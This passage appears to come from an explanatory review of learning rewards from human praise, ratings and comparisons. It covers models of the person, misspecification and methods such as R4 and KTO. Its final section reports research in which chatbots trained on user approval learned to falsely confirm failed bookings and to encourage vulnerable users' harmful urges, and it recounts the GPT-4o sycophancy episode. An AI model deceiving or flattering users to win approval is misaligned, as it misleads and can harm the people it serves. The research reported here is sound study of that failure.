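Suppose that silence stands for an equal mixture of what praise and scolding stand for, β is 1, and scolding carries an effort penalty of 5 while the other responses carry none. The owner then praises a step 95 per cent of the time if it is 6 better than she expected. If it is 6 worse, she stays silent 84 per cent of the time and scolds only 11 per cent, much like a reward-focused trainer. Jeon and colleagues note that their model could include a person's effort as a penalty of this kind.

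The strength of a response raises a similar problem. If mild praise stands for a mixture of the two routes, it can never be the most likely response, so the choice model predicts that people will prefer the ends of the scale. A model that uses thresholds to turn rewards into ratings avoids this, because each rating is the most likely one over some range of rewards if the thresholds are far enough apart. But its ratings no longer stand for routes, so it replaces the choice model instead of extending it.

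Delayed feedback needs a different grounding. If the owner says "good" half a second late, she may mean any of the last few steps. The grounding function can map her praise to several steps with different probabilities, but the rule averages their rewards. Suppose one of two steps was 6 better than she expected and the other was exactly what she expected. Averaging the rewards gives a 95 per cent probability of praise. But if she was reacting to only one of them, and was equally likely to mean either, the correct figure is 75 per cent. The robot should therefore treat the step she meant as another unknown. It could also ask her. Jeon and colleagues suggest a new kind of feedback in which a person picks out the best part of a run.

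Baur and colleagues deal with both delay and silence in their model of an off switch. The probability that the person stops the robot at a given step, if she hasn't done so already, is

1 − exp(−λ × accumulated regret)

where λ measures how unforgiving she is, and older mistakes count for less. In the small room, stepping onto the rug has a regret of 2.29 if the owner minds. With λ = 0.5 and regret that halves at each step, she stops the robot immediately 68 per cent of the time. If she hasn't, she stops it at the next step 44 per cent of the time, so a late reaction still counts against the original mistake. She lets it cross undisturbed only 18 per cent of the time. If she doesn't mind, crossing has no regret and she never stops it. A silent crossing would therefore lower the probability that she minds from 50 to 15 per cent. However, a single accidental press would make the robot certain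 that she minds, because the model allows no stops without a mistake.

### When the person is trying to teach

The choice model scores praise by what the robot has just done, but an owner who wants to teach may be thinking about what it will do next. A different grounding could represent this by mapping each of the owner's responses to the robot's behaviour after it hears that response. Under that grounding, an owner who understands that a robot is exploiting her praise should change how she praises it. The trainers in Ho and colleagues' experiments showed no sign of doing this.

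Milli studied a related problem with demonstrations. A *literal* person simply acts to get the reward, while a *pedagogic* person acts so that an observer can work out what the reward is. A robot can assume either. If U is the payoff that the person and the robot share, then

U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal person does. The second holds because no robot does better with a literal person than the literal robot. So a robot that wrongly assumes a person is literal does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes a person is pedagogic.

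Milli checked this with routes that 60 people on Mechanical Turk had taken through grids with three colours of tile, each either safe or dangerous. Some of them knew that another person would learn from their route. Even for these people, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic one, though not significantly. The pedagogic robot did better with simulated people who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so real teachers must differ from that model. The literal model described 30 per cent of them better than the pedagogic model did. When the simulation used that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, which explained only part of its poor performance with real people.

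This supports keeping the simpler model for demonstrations. It is weaker evidence about praise, because people can walk to the door for their own benefit but usually praise a robot only to influence it.

### Objections from the reviewers

Jeon and colleagues published their paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that makes its reviews public. The four reviewers liked the idea but raised several objections:

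| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| The framework reveals no new method | It led to the idea of meta-choice |
| People may not follow the Boltzmann rule | The assumption is wrong if applied naively, but better models of people can be added |
| Some kinds of feedback take more effort than others | A learner can weigh information against effort or work within a budget |
| There is no evaluation, and learning may be very inefficient | The grid example uses real calculations, and further simulations are possible |

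The reply about effort covers only half of the problem. A learner that knows demonstrations are tiring can ask for fewer of them. But if the owner avoids scolding because she finds it unpleasant, the meaning of her silence changes too, and the learner has to include that unpleasantness in its model of her choices. The authors did not directly answer the point about inefficiency. Baur and colleagues later made a similar criticism, that the framework alone doesn't provide a method that works on large problems.

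One reviewer also asked Jeon and colleagues what kind of feedback would not fit, and their reply gave no example. Answering the separate question about the Boltzmann rule, they noted that a robot could detect when that assumption is wrong, because no reward function would explain the person's choices well. This works for comparisons. If the owner always prefers the first route to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, no reward function can explain her choices. Detection is harder with praise, because the robot doesn't know what route she expected. Frequent praise could mean that she expected little, and frequent punishment that she expected a lot, so very few patterns of praise and punishment would count as a poor fit.

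With enough adjustments, the model can reproduce any pattern. If the score of each response is the logarithm of its observed probability, the Boltzmann rule returns those probabilities. An engineer who can choose the options, their meanings and their drawbacks after seeing the data can therefore always get a good fit, so a good fit obtained this way is not evidence of how people decide to praise.

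The model makes real predictions only if the engineer fixes these things in advance. For example, a robot could learn from its owner's comparisons how much she minds it crossing the rug, and then predict how often she will scold it for doing so. A wrong prediction would be evidence against using one model for both comparisons and scolding.

A model that predicts a person's behaviour better can still be worse at identifying their goal. In Milli's example, this happens because the worse predictor's error offsets a mistaken assumption about how common each goal is.

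The reviewers eventually accepted Jeon and colleagues' paper. According to the decision summary, they concluded that the framework helps researchers compare methods and that meta-choice was new and useful enough. However, the evidence for meta-choice came entirely from simulations, and one reviewer had suggested testing whether people choose between kinds of feedback as the framework predicts.

### Learning from several kinds of feedback

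*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes three ways to combine kinds of feedback. A system can convert one kind into another, for example by turning demonstrations into comparisons. It can treat them all as evidence about the same hidden quantity, as the choice model does. Or it can use them for different purposes, for example using one kind for the goal and another for safety limits.

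Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and driving. The six were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. The last two generally worked best and held up well when the researchers added errors, which hurt ratings and comparisons more. This advantage may partly come from the simulation, because the group scores were averages of the true reward, whereas a real person would have to estimate them.

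Metz and colleagues then averaged the reward functions they had learned from the six kinds. With one walking robot, the average did as well as the best single kind, but with another it did no better than a typical one. This is not a test of multiplying probabilities, because each reward function came from only one kind of feedback and a simple average gives weak evidence as much influence as strong evidence. (A version that weighted them by their estimated certainty also had failures.)

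Baur and colleagues instead train one network on demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together. The network estimates a single reward function and its uncertainty, and they multiply the probabilities of all the signals. In their tests, this worked better than learning from any one kind alone, and the resulting behaviour also held up better when the environment changed. They keep the choice model's hidden reward function, but they don't model ratings and stops as Boltzmann choices between trajectories. Most of the practical benefit of unifying feedback may therefore come from the shared reward function, and engineers can use whatever model of the person suits each signal.

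### Learning from graded ratings

Ratings can show that both options are bad, which comparisons can't. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduced a method called R4 that learns from labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". It takes one clip with each label and ranks the clips by predicted return. It then adjusts the reward function to reduce the difference between the ranks and the labels.

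Suppose the labels count as 0, 1 and 2, and R4 ranks the "bad" clip above the "neutral" one. The error is

[(1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)²] / 3 = 2/3

In practice R4 uses a smoothed version of the ranks, so that small changes to the reward function change the error gradually.

This method gets many comparisons from a few labels. If the owner labels 30 clips, ten with each of three labels, she has implicitly made 300 comparisons between clips with different labels.

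An earlier method by White and colleagues divides predicted returns into fixed bands, one for each label, and pulls each clip's predicted return towards the middle of its band. Kharyal and colleagues prove that this can exclude the person's true reward function. R4 needs no fixed bands. If the ratings contain no errors and the network can represent the true reward function, R4's best solutions are exactly the reward functions that score every higher-rated clip above every lower-rated one.

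But R4 uses only the order of the labels. Adding the same amount to every predicted return leaves the ranks unchanged, so R4 loses the information that a "good" clip was good in absolute terms. That information was one of the reasons to prefer ratings.

The assumption of error-free ratings is also unrealistic, since people in Yu and colleagues' study often scored the same clip differently the second time. Still, when real people rated two robot tasks, Kharyal and colleagues found that R4 outperformed White and colleagues' method, even though the participants differed considerably. The participants also said that rating took little mental effort.

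R4 partly allows for changing standards by merging the lowest ratings into one and adding new ratings at the top as the learner improves. This helps if the owner stops distinguishing between different kinds of bad behaviour, but not if she rates the long way round "good" in the first week and "bad" in the fifth, because no reward function can rank a route above itself.

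## What goes wrong when the model of the person is mistaken

A robot that learns from praise has to make assumptions about the person giving it, and some of them will be false. One response is to keep the robot's model of the person simple. Milli and Dragan (2019) support this in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* by proving that literal robots cope better than pedagogic ones when the model is wrong. But simple models also carry risks. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a robot that treats a biased person as merely careless can do worse than one that ignores her behaviour.

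Whether a richer model of the person is worth the risk depends partly on what the robot gets wrong about her. It may be wrong about which options she had, how reliably she picks the better one, or what standard she judges by.

### Options the person never had

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She never notices the cheaper packet beside it, which has more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use this example to introduce errors in the choice set.

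The same thing can happen in the owner's small room. Suppose a chair blocks the detour and the robot hasn't noticed. The owner minds about the rug, but she can only cross it or stay put, so she crosses. If the robot thinks she chose between crossing and the detour, the probability it assigns to her minding falls from 50 to 10 per cent. It should have stayed at about 50 per cent, since she would have crossed whether or not she minded.

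Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on four grids with patches of lava, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 2. A simulated person demonstrated the best route on her own list of options, and the robot interpreted it using a different list. The researchers then measured how much less reward this robot earned than one that knew the person's real options.

| Robot's list compared with hers | Could she take the best route on either list? | Average loss |
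|---|---|---|
| Shorter | Yes | 0.04 |
| Longer | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some routes missing, others added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Longer | No | 0.23 |
| Some routes missing, others added | No | 2.06 |

A negative loss means the error happened to help. The median loss was zero in all five cases, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7.

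The first two rows cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the person would demonstrate the same route from either list, swapping her list with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain, so the average loss is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. With real blind spots, they may not be equally likely.

The last row is so bad because the person's choice can be the worst route on the robot's list, as happened in the blocked room. Crossing was the better of the owner's two real options. But she minds about the rug, so crossing was the worse of the two options the robot considered, and the robot learned the opposite of the truth.

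On a fifth grid, the simulated person had the natural habit of considering only routes that ended at the goal, so she overlooked a route that would have avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The robot assumed that she had considered that route and rejected it, and lost 0.67 as a result.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of the things a person could have done. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) recommends a short list, containing only the routes she has demonstrated and those she could have produced with small changes to her input. These recommendations are more compatible than they look, because the worst errors occur when the list both leaves out something the person could do and includes something she couldn't. Making the list complete avoids the first mistake, and adding to it cautiously avoids the second.

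These experiments used only demonstrations. When people teach with praise and scolding, the option most obviously missing from the robot's list of their choices is silence. Freedman and colleagues point out that a choice outside the list is easy to detect, and say the robot should then fall back on some safe behaviour. By that reasoning, a robot that expects either praise or scolding should become cautious whenever its owner says nothing, but a system that discards silence would miss this sign that its list is incomplete.

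### Trusting the person too much

Suppose the owner minds about the rug but accidentally picks the route over it when the robot shows her both routes. If the robot started at 50 per cent, its new belief that she minds depends on how reliable it thinks she is:

| Assumed β | Probability that she minds, after her mistake |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a person makes a mistake, the probability of her choice under her true reward function falls at least exponentially as β, the rationality level the system assumes, rises. If she never makes mistakes, her true reward function remains among the best explanations for any β. The researchers therefore recommend assuming a low β when there is no good estimate of it.

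A better solution is to measure β. This is difficult when the goal is also unknown, because the Boltzmann rule can't separate the two. Ghosal and colleagues first gave people a known goal, then found the β that best explained their responses. They measured β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and uses of an off switch, since some kinds of feedback may be harder to give than others.

In simulations with very careless people, a robot with a fitted β did nearly as well as one given the true value, and much better than one with β fixed at 1. Fitting β also helped with some people who didn't follow the Boltzmann rule, such as those who cared too little about the future. It didn't help with people who overestimated their chances of a good outcome. No single β described them well, and the best value changed with their goal.

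The researchers also tested seven people, who gave demonstrations with slippery controls and answered easy comparison questions. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, where people made few mistakes. The benefit was particularly large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request.

Underestimating a person's reliability can do harm when a robot is choosing which kind of feedback to ask for. In one simulation, people answered comparisons very reliably (β = 10) but gave poor demonstrations (β = 0.1). A robot that assumed β = 1 for both underrated the comparisons and asked for the wrong kind of feedback. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable, but less informative when people were careless. A careless demonstrator may pick any of a huge number of routes, many of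 which reveal little about her goal, while the robot can choose two informative routes for a comparison.

Ghosal and colleagues didn't test praise or punishment, but the advice to guess low fits Griffith and colleagues' warning about overestimating a trainer's consistency in Advise. It also fits the simulations in which a robot trusted a person's meta-choice too much.

### When a bias is informative

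A person's irrationality can make her goal easier to infer if the robot knows about it. Suppose the owner is impatient and discounts future reward by a factor of 0.5 per step instead of 0.9. If her penalty for the rug is P, the route over it is worth 5 − P to her, and the detour is worth 0.5³ × 10 = 1.25. She crosses the rug if P is below 3.75 and otherwise takes the detour.

| Penalty for the rug | Patient owner | Impatient owner |
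|---|---|---|
| 2 | Detour | Crosses |
| 4 | Detour | Detour |

A patient owner takes the same route with either penalty, so the robot can't tell which one is hers. It can infer the penalty from the impatient owner's route, because that route changes with the penalty. But if the robot wrongly assumes that she is patient and never errs, it will conclude from her crossing that the penalty is below 1.71, when it is 2.

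Chan and colleagues tested several biases in simulated people, including impatience, excessive optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. In small random environments, every bias except one had some setting at which a robot with a correct model of the bias learned more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one. The exception was a bias in how people weigh gains and losses.

The same thing happened in a driving simulator with four possible goals. When the simulated driver planned seven steps ahead, the robot learned almost nothing, because the driver merged between two cars whatever the goal was. A driver who planned only three steps ahead drove worse, sometimes swerving off the road to overtake, but this showed how much the driver cared about speed. From this driver, the robot gained about half the information it needed to identify the goal.

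When Chan and colleagues had the robot wrongly assume that biased people followed the Boltzmann rule with β = 10, its inferences were sometimes worse than its starting beliefs. Some of this error may have come from the high β rather than the shape of the rule, since Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted β helped with impatient people. But even with a fitted β, the Boltzmann model often did much worse than a correct model of the bias.

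The richer model didn't have to be exact. In many cases, a robot that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed the Boltzmann rule. Modelling impatience as a lower discount rate helped even when the simulated person actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead, and the reverse was also true. This favours richer models when there is good evidence for a particular bias. Milli and Dragan's result shows the risk of assuming something about the person, such as an intention to teach, that may not be true.

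### How much a small error matters

No model of a person is perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

When actions can vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can make the robot's inference about her goals badly wrong. The proof uses a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but, under certain goals, strongly favours the precise angles that the robot happened to record. These angles cover such a tiny range that her overall behaviour hardly changes, but they are the only actions the robot saw. Real people are unlikely to be biased in this way.

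The encouraging result puts a limit on the error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model

The error in the model is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number c describes how sharply the logarithm of a choice's probability curves downward as the reward function changes. The guarantee holds only if c is above zero for both the person and the model. Roughly, this means that raising the reward for chocolate can't make somebody who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla.

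Hong and colleagues checked this with data from ten people who tried to land a simulated spacecraft. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and mixed it with a near-perfect pilot to create models of the players with varying accuracy. As the model became more accurate, the robot's estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved.

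*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues, because they assume that perfect knowledge of the person would identify her reward function uniquely, and their limit on the error becomes useless as c approaches zero. They also measure only the error in the reward function, and note that in some environments a small error in it can lead to very bad behaviour.

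Their guarantee doesn't cover every trainer. It excludes, for example, an owner in the larger room who always expects the best route for her goal. Under the choice model, she has a 50 per cent probability of punishing the four-step crossing for any rug penalty from 0 to 2, because crossing is then the best route. Above 2, the probability starts to rise, so its logarithm is flat and then bends upward, and the condition fails.

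### One punishment, several goals

The hardest error to detect is a mistake about the standard the trainer judges by, which in the choice model is the route she expected. If the robot knows neither that route nor her goal, different combinations of the two can explain the same feedback.

Suppose the robot crosses the rug in the larger room in five steps, one more than necessary. Each step costs 1 and β is 1. Three owners with different goals could respond in exactly the same way:

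| Extra penalty for the rug | What the crossing is worth | What she expected | What that is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | The four-step crossing | −4 |
| 2 | −7 | The six-step detour | −6 |
| 4 | −9 | An eight-step detour | −8 |

Each owner finds the crossing one unit worse than she expected, so each punishes it 73 per cent of the time. A thousand crossings would let the robot measure that percentage more precisely, but it still couldn't determine whether to hurry or to keep off the rug.

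Trying another route helps if the owner's expectation stays the same. When the robot takes the six-step detour, the owner who only wants speed and expects a four-step crossing praises it 12 per cent of the time, while the owner with a rug penalty of 2 praises it 50 per cent. In general, a fixed standard cancels out when the robot compares two of its own routes, so it can learn which one the owner prefers, but not whether either is good.

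But people's expectations change. After watching the robot take the detour for a week, all three owners may expect it to do so again. Each would then praise it half the time, and the robot would be back where it started.

This works for any goal and any pattern of feedback. For each route, the engineer can set

reward of the expected route = reward of the actual route − (log-odds of praise) / β

and the model will fit perfectly. Some of these expectations may be absurd, such as a route to the door in half a step, and the robot can rule those out. The table shows that sensible ones can remain.

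Even when a robot shows its owner two routes and asks which she prefers, so that both sides of the comparison are known, her answer can depend on hidden expectations. If a route stops partway, she may be guessing what would happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) considers two people comparing routes, one of whom wrongly believes that the robot can move through walls. It finds that the robot can recover their shared goal if it models what each person expects to follow. The robot learns faster if both routes in a pair end in the same place, because the person then expects the same thing to happen after each.

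### What the theorems say about praise

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what a learner could discover about a reward function from unlimited data:

| Source of data | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann choices between any two pieces of behaviour, however short | Only the rewards of impossible moves |
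| Boltzmann choices between complete runs | Potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and the rewards of moves that never occur |
| The exact return of every complete run | The same, except that every starting state must have a potential of 0 |
| Error-free choices between pieces of behaviour | At least the scale of the rewards, and sometimes more |

Error-free choices reveal less than Boltzmann choices because they include no mistakes to show how much better one option is than another. Without that information, a robot may be unable to decide whether a small risk of slipping onto the rug is worth taking.

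These results apply to praise only under certain conditions. If the robot knows which route its owner expected, her praise is a Boltzmann choice between two known routes, and enough varied comparisons would identify her goal as the table describes. If her ratings reported the exact return of each run, the third row would apply. The theorems don't cover praise measured against an expectation the robot doesn't know. They also assume that the model of the person, including β, is correct and that the robot stays in the same environment.

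In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens without a model of the person. They divide behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns goals into actions and includes all of the person's biases. They first prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour anyway.

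Preferring simple explanations does not rule out such planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, several silly explanations are about as simple as any can be. One is that the person wants nothing and acts by reflex. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment. And any sensible explanation in which she pursues a goal with certain biases is about as simple as one in which she wants the opposite and systematically works against herself.

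The argument also applies to feedback if pressing a button counts as one of the person's actions. The owner who praises the detour might want a clean rug, or she might want a dirty one and praise everything she dislikes. No amount of praise can rule out the second explanation without an assumption about how people use praise.

This doesn't prove that feedback is uninformative once an engineer makes such an assumption. It also doesn't show which assumptions are enough, or that the trade-off between goals and expectations occurs in every model. The trade-off comes from the log-odds formula and appears even if the owner follows the Boltzmann rule exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, and infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone.

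### People who are still learning

People may also make choices before they know what they want. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of someone who tries films of many genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. A recommendation system that assumed the early choices reflected a settled preference would misjudge this viewer's taste.

If the system assumes only that the average gap between the viewer's choices and the best choice will disappear over time, it can do well by predicting that the latest choice is the best one. It can't learn more than that, because someone who now watches only thrillers might dislike everything else or enjoy all genres equally.

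The system can learn more if the viewer follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β and gradually forms better estimates of each genre. It counts the viewer's choices and uses them to infer how much the viewer values each genre. If the viewer picks 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 horror films and β is 1, thrillers are worth ln(60 / 30) ≈ 0.7 more than comedies, and comedies ln(30 / 10) ≈ 1.1 more than horror. The viewer's early experiments distort the counts, but their influence fades. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on the total error, though the limit is weaker if the viewer rarely picks some of the options.

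Their paper is purely theoretical and covers the choices people make for themselves, not the feedback they give a machine. But trainers also learn. A new owner may not know how fast her robot can move. Once she finds out, she may scold it for a route she used to praise, even though her goal is the same. A robot that assumed her expectations were fixed would infer that she had changed her mind about the rug.

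### Allowing for doubt and asking the person

As a precaution, a robot can keep several models of the person and use her behaviour to judge which one fits. Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that its owner is careless (β = 0.5) and careful (β = 3). She mistakenly picks the route over the rug in the small room. The robot's belief that she minds the rug being crossed falls to 13 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent if it had been sure she was careful. If she then picks the detour three times in a row, that belief rises to 85 per cent, and the robot becomes 99 per cent sure that she is careless.

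I-SABL similarly averages over possible rates of silence, which is how it avoided SABL's failures when SABL assumed the wrong training strategy. This evidence comes mainly from simulated trainers that fitted one of the possibilities, and the method offers no protection if the real trainer fits none of them. Considering every possible model of the person wouldn't solve this, because by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem any goal would then fit the person's behaviour.

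The robot can also tell the person what it has inferred and let her correct it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested this in *From Weights to Words* with choices between films and between responses to moral dilemmas. Two films differ in many ways at once, so a choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered. The researchers had a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option and condense them into ten dimensions, such as humour or emotional depth.

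About 450 people took part in each study, and each made 20 choices. After every choice, some participants saw three statements about what it implied, such as that they loved humour. One group could accept or remove each statement, while another could change its strength. The table shows how much these corrections improved predictions of the participants' other choices, compared with a model that used the same ten dimensions but only the choices themselves:

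| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or remove | +4.5 percentage points | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Change the strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Corrections helped most after only a few choices, when the model had little else to learn from. Even without corrections, a model restricted to the ten dimensions predicted choices 7 to 8 percentage points better than one restricted to ten random dimensions.

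In all four cases, participants preferred the summary of their tastes that took their corrections into account. This was true even of the group that accepted or removed statements about films, whose corrections didn't improve predictions. People's approval of an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

Wojtowicz and colleagues studied choices between two visible options, but their idea would also suit praise and punishment. After a scolding for the five-step crossing, the robot could ask whether its owner wanted it to be faster or to stay off the rug. Her answer could distinguish between goals that repeated scoldings for the same crossing would not. The engineer should still check whether the corrected model better predicts the owner's later feedback, since the owner might agree to an explanation just because it sounds reasonable.

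## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in training language models

The robot's owner praises it to teach it something, but somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a letter just wants the letter, and may not care whether the chatbot learns from the thumbs under its answer. Most people never press them. The people who do press them want different things, and each rates only a few answers, so a learner can't infer one person's habits as I-SABL did with dog trainers.

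The four readings of feedback still apply, but some of their problems change. Developers often score each answer separately, as a single action, which removes most of the praise loops that kept the owner's robot from reaching the door. But a thumbs-up still doesn't show what the user meant by it. She may have pressed it because the answer was right, because she had expected worse, or because she was saying goodbye and felt friendly.

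### Three ways to use a rating

A developer can train a second network to predict approval. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe predictors of this kind for the AI characters that people chat with on Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Given a conversation and an answer, the network estimates the probability p of a thumbs-up. Training reduces the loss

−[s · ln p + (1 − s) · ln(1 − p)]

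where s is 1 if the user gave a thumbs-up and 0 if she didn't. Silence and a thumbs-down therefore count the same. If reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards answers with a high p, approval has become a quantity to maximise.

Alternatively, the developer can use the predictor only to rank answers. The chatbot writes several answers to each prompt, the predictor scores them, and the developer trains the chatbot to imitate the highest-scoring one.

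A third option is to adjust the chatbot directly from the ratings, without a separate predictor.

### KTO and its reference point

In early 2024, the leading methods for training language models on human feedback needed comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are much easier to collect, but each one concerns a single answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that learns from these ratings. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

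KTO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before training, π₀. The "reward" of answer y to prompt x is

r = ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

so it is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The reference point z is the average of r over the answers the model would now give. The value of a rated answer is

v = λ₊ · σ(β(r − z)) after a thumbs-up

v = λ₋ · σ(β(z − r)) after a thumbs-down

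where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) and the two λs weight the two kinds of rating. The loss is the average of λ − v, using the λ that belongs to each rating.

Suppose β and both weights are 1, and training has doubled the probability of an answer that got a thumbs-up. Then r is ln 2, or about 0.69. If z is 0.2, the value is 0.62. If training has changed the model so much that z is also 0.69, the value is 0.5. A crude change that raises r and z by the same amount doesn't increase the value, so the model has to learn what made this answer good.

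When both weights are 1, the value of a thumbs-up has the same formula as the probability of praise in Jeon and colleagues' choice model, with the reference point z in place of the reward of the behaviour the trainer expected. But z comes from the model's own answers, so r − z is closer to an advantage, the measure of improvement in the third view.

A user's expectations might instead come from last month's version of the chatbot or from a rival product. They also differ between users. A tourist may be happy with a rough translation that a professional translator would find unacceptable, but KTO gives both the same reference point. In practice it calculates one z for each small batch of prompts, rather than one for each prompt. It matches each prompt in the batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. The reference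 point also moves as training changes the model, while the recorded ratings stay the same.

KTO differs from the choice model in what it does with the formula, too. Somebody who believed the choice model would look for the reward that makes the observed ratings most probable, which means minimising −ln σ instead of 1 − σ. This changes how strongly a thumbs-up affects the model:

| β(r − z) for an answer with a thumbs-up | Effect under −ln σ | Effect under KTO |
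|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In KTO, a thumbs-up has almost no effect on training if the model scores the answer far below its usual ones. This protects the model from accidental ratings, but as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge, correct ratings that are hard to learn from may also have little effect.

They tested both differences by changing one part of KTO at a time. The table gives scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. DPO (direct preference optimisation) is a popular method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

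| Method | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with −ln σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |

The version closest to the choice model did worse than standard KTO. This is weak evidence against the choice model, because the benchmarks measure mathematics and reasoning, not whether the language model learned what the raters wanted. In most of their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues also derived the ratings from existing comparisons rather than using real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They labelled the preferred answer "desirable" and the other "undesirable", although the other answer may have been good too.

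Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also draws less on psychology than its name suggests. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, the typical person weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, but KTO weights them equally by default.

KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. With one 7-billion-parameter model, it still did so after the researchers threw away 90 per cent of the desirable answers, so it didn't need matched pairs. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) applied KTO to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) built on it to make reasoning models more factual. Meta's chatbots used DPO and reinforcement learning instead.

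### When approval becomes the goal

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used KTO to study what happens when a chatbot learns repeatedly from its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users.

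In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but its booking tool always returned an error that the users couldn't see. They tended to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often told users that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

These thumbs-up were reasonable, given what the users believed. But a user who can't see the error is just as likely to approve of a false confirmation as a true one, so her approval is no evidence that she has a ticket. A learner could account for this only if it modelled what she could see.

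In another setting, users told the chatbot about a harmful urge, such as a temptation to use drugs. The researchers made most users respond well to sensible advice and a few approve of encouragement to act on the urge. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to such encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the description of their character and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The average rating would not reveal this problem.

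Two remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training set, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the drug conversations, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking task, however, this led the chatbot to replace false confirmations with subtler attempts to discourage the user from booking.

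Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and they admit that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. Their experiments show what this kind of training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how common such users are. A real case followed within six months.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Three days later, the company began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. According to the company's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had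 been limiting flattery. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

This account says user ratings likely contributed but doesn't isolate their effect. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), emphasized them more and said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

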